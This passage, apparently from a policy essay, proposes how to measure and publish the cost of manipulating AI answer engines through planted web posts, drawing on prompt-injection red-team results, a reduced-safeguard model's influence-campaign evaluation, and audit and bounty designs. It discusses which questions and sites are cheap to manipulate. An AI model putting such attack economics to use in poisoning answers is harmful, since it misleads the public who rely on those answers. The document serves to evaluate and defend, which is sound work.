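| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 86.87% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
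| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |

Opus 5 looked more than three times as resistant as Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker, but against the stronger one it was the least resistant of the four models, Fable 5.1 included. If two developers had each hired a different attacker, readers would have learned almost nothing from their published figures about which model was safer.

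So the same testers should test both engines, with the same questions, in the same weeks and for the same number of hours each. They should use different attacks on each engine, because engines cite different sites, and posts on a site that one engine ignores would make that engine look impossible to manipulate. Reusing attacks also favours whichever engine the testers didn't develop them on. Anthropic notes that models which were targets in Gray Swan's competitions usually do worse on the resulting benchmark, and it now leaves such models out of its comparison. For answer engines, it would be better to give testers equal time to develop new attacks on each one.

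The safeguards have to match as well. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their protections specific to prompt injection, whereas OpenAI reports results for a version of Astra with safeguards switched on. The sets of attacks also differed slightly, with 1,804 in one card and 1,810 in the other. Fable 5.1's 1.0% and Astra's 8.5% are probably the most comparable published figures from any two developers, and even they come from different tests. For answer engines, the simplest rule is to test the product that the public uses, with everything switched on.

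Some of the questions need to stay secret, since a developer could otherwise fix only the answers on the panel. OpenAI does something similar in its jailbreak tests, where half of the prompts come from an attacker program that OpenAI didn't use to generate training data. If it takes 20 posts to manipulate Cedar's answers to the public questions but only 5 for the secret ones, the developer has probably tuned the engine to the panel.

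Test questions are hard to keep secret because the developer's servers record them as soon as testers ask them. Testers can hide a question for a while by using ordinary accounts and mixing it in with many unrelated questions. It is safer to treat every question as public after one round and replace it with a new one of the same kind.

### Would published prices help attackers?

A developer might reasonably refuse to disclose that two posts are enough to change some of its answers. An attacker who read Cedar's report would learn which kinds of question are cheap to manipulate, roughly how many posts to buy, and whether a rival engine is cheaper to manipulate.

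Attackers can already get much of this information. Vendors advertise their prices, and placing a $14 order is a quicker way to find out whether an attack works than reading a report. Newspapers have also reported since the BBC's hot-dog hoax that little-covered subjects are easy to manipulate. Attackers don't have the wording of successful posts, the list of sites or the specific questions that were cheap to manipulate. A useful report can leave these out, since readers need only the number of posts, the type of site and the level of coverage.

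The objection is stronger when an answer is easy to manipulate and could hurt people. If ten posts can change Cedar's answer about a drug dose, the testers should tell the developer privately and give it a fixed time, such as 90 days, to fix the answer before the result enters the published figures. Without a deadline, a developer could keep its worst results out of every report for as long as it was still working on fixes.

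Publishing a ranking of engines by manipulation cost would still help an attacker who didn't care which engine to target. But most attackers want to reach particular readers and will target the engines those readers use. Readers have no other way to learn that one engine repeats planted text far more readily than another, so publication seems worth the risk for everything except the specific dangerous answers.

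### Weak tests

Keeping the questions secret doesn't stop a developer from testing badly. A weak testing team usually reports a higher manipulation cost than a strong one, so a developer can raise the reported cost just by giving the team a small budget.

Publishing the budget helps, but it doesn't show whether 500 hours of testing were done by beginners or experts. Testers could show their skill by also attacking a reference engine, an open-source system that never changes and uses a stored copy of the web. If earlier teams had needed only 3 posts to manipulate a set of answers on the reference engine and Cedar's testers needed 12, readers would know to distrust the figure of 10 posts reported for Cedar. The reference questions would also need replacing from time to time, because testers could learn them.

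Testing a minimum set of known attacks would catch the crudest evasion, such as reporting that manipulation takes 40 posts without trying a published method that needs only 5. Anthropic warns, however, that fixed sets can give a false sense of security.

### Figures that expire

Anthropic published the results for Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026. It released the next version on November 9 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so the September results described its latest model for only ten weeks. An answer engine changes even faster than its model because its index and ranking change too. The results of a six-week test like Cedar's could be out of date soon after publication.

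Finding the cheapest attack takes a long time, but repeating it is quick. At Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, an answer that reads 20,000 tokens and writes 1,000 costs about 20 cents, so 3,000 answers would cost about $600 before any charge for searches. A developer could rerun its known attacks in a closed copy every month for roughly that amount. The rerun would show whether an update had made those attacks cheaper, but not whether someone had invented a better one.

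The cost of an attack can also change as models improve. Anthropic tests whether its models could run an influence campaign on simulated social platforms, which involves creating accounts, posting for several weeks and coping with bans and posting limits. It uses a version of each model with reduced training against harmful behaviour. In a scenario about discouraging people from voting, this version of Mythos 5.1 scored 29.5 out of 32, compared with 24.0 for Mythos 5. The models that Anthropic releases refuse such tasks, and the test uses simulated readers, so it doesn't measure whether real people would believe the posts. But an attacker targeting an answer engine only has to get the posts online. If software can do that work, the $10 of labour in Cedar's price per post could fall to cents, and the dollar figures would be wrong even if the number of posts stayed the same.

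When developers improve their testing method, they should show how the new figures compare with the old ones. Anthropic did this well by running both of Gray Swan's coding attackers on the same four models and publishing both sets of results, so readers can see how much of the change came from the attacker. The card for Fable 5.2 again has a section on prompt injection, according to the contents of Mowshowitz's (2026) review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Manipulation costs would also be more useful as a series, with one entry per version. Each entry should carry an expiry date, perhaps three months after the test or the release of the next major version, whichever comes first.

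### Costs that other websites set

Developers can fairly complain that they don't control Reddit's rules for new accounts or the price of a phone number in Britain. Liu and colleagues use the term "citation–governance gap" for this problem, in which an engine keeps citing a site while someone else decides who can publish there. If Sohu stopped checking identities, the dollar cost of manipulating every engine that cites it would fall, even though no developer had changed anything.

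Cedar's report addresses much of this by reporting posts and dollars separately, so readers can see whether a site changed the price of a post or the engine changed the number of posts needed.

Developers also choose which sites their engines rely on, so the complaint is only half right. In the political tests by Mochizuki and colleagues, GPT-5 cited almost no pages of a kind anyone can publish, while Gemini took more than a tenth of its citations from them, although both had the same web to draw on. A developer that cites a site with weak checks makes its own security depend on them, much as a bank that lets customers reset passwords by text message depends on the phone company's checks. An extra field in the report could give the share of citations from sites with low, medium and high barriers to publication. Developers can count citations every day without planting any content, so this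 field would give early warning with little effort.

A developer could still raise its reported manipulation cost in the wrong way, by having its AI cite only governments and large newspapers. The cost of getting a true correction into the answers, reported alongside it, would then rise too, because a small museum with a new admission charge would struggle to get its own page cited.

### Who should do the measuring

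Developers can measure manipulation costs most cheaply. They can copy their own engine, reset it after each attempt and see whether a planted page failed at retrieval or at adoption. Outsiders have to guess where it failed. Developers also have the most to gain from reporting a high cost. Self-reporting is a sensible way to start, particularly for monthly reruns, but self-reported figures shouldn't be compared across developers.

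Outside auditors can test every engine the same way, and Gray Swan's work shows that developers will accept this. But auditors make mistakes, as with the thinking setting, although Gray Swan found that one itself. They also depend on the developer for access. Anthropic now requires outside tests of its models to run with its blocking filters on. This is defensible for security reasons and brings the test closer to what users get, but it lets the company being tested set some of the conditions. An auditor's report should list these conditions, who paid for the test, and whether the developer could delay publication.

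Unlike an audit, a standing bounty is open all year to anyone with an idea. The developer or auditor would run a closed copy of the engine and pay for any method that reaches the threshold with fewer posts than the best known method. An unclaimed bounty is weak evidence of safety, so a bounty works best as a check on the other two. For example, if an outsider wins the bounty a week after an audit, the audit wasn't thorough enough.

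The developer, the auditor and people claiming the bounty will sometimes report different costs. Suppose Cedar's developer reports 20 posts for a question, the auditor reports 10, and a student then claims the bounty with 4. If all three used the same engine version, threshold and class of adversary, each figure is an upper limit on the minimum number of posts needed. Once the auditor has repeated the student's attack, the published cost should therefore be 4, not an average of the three.
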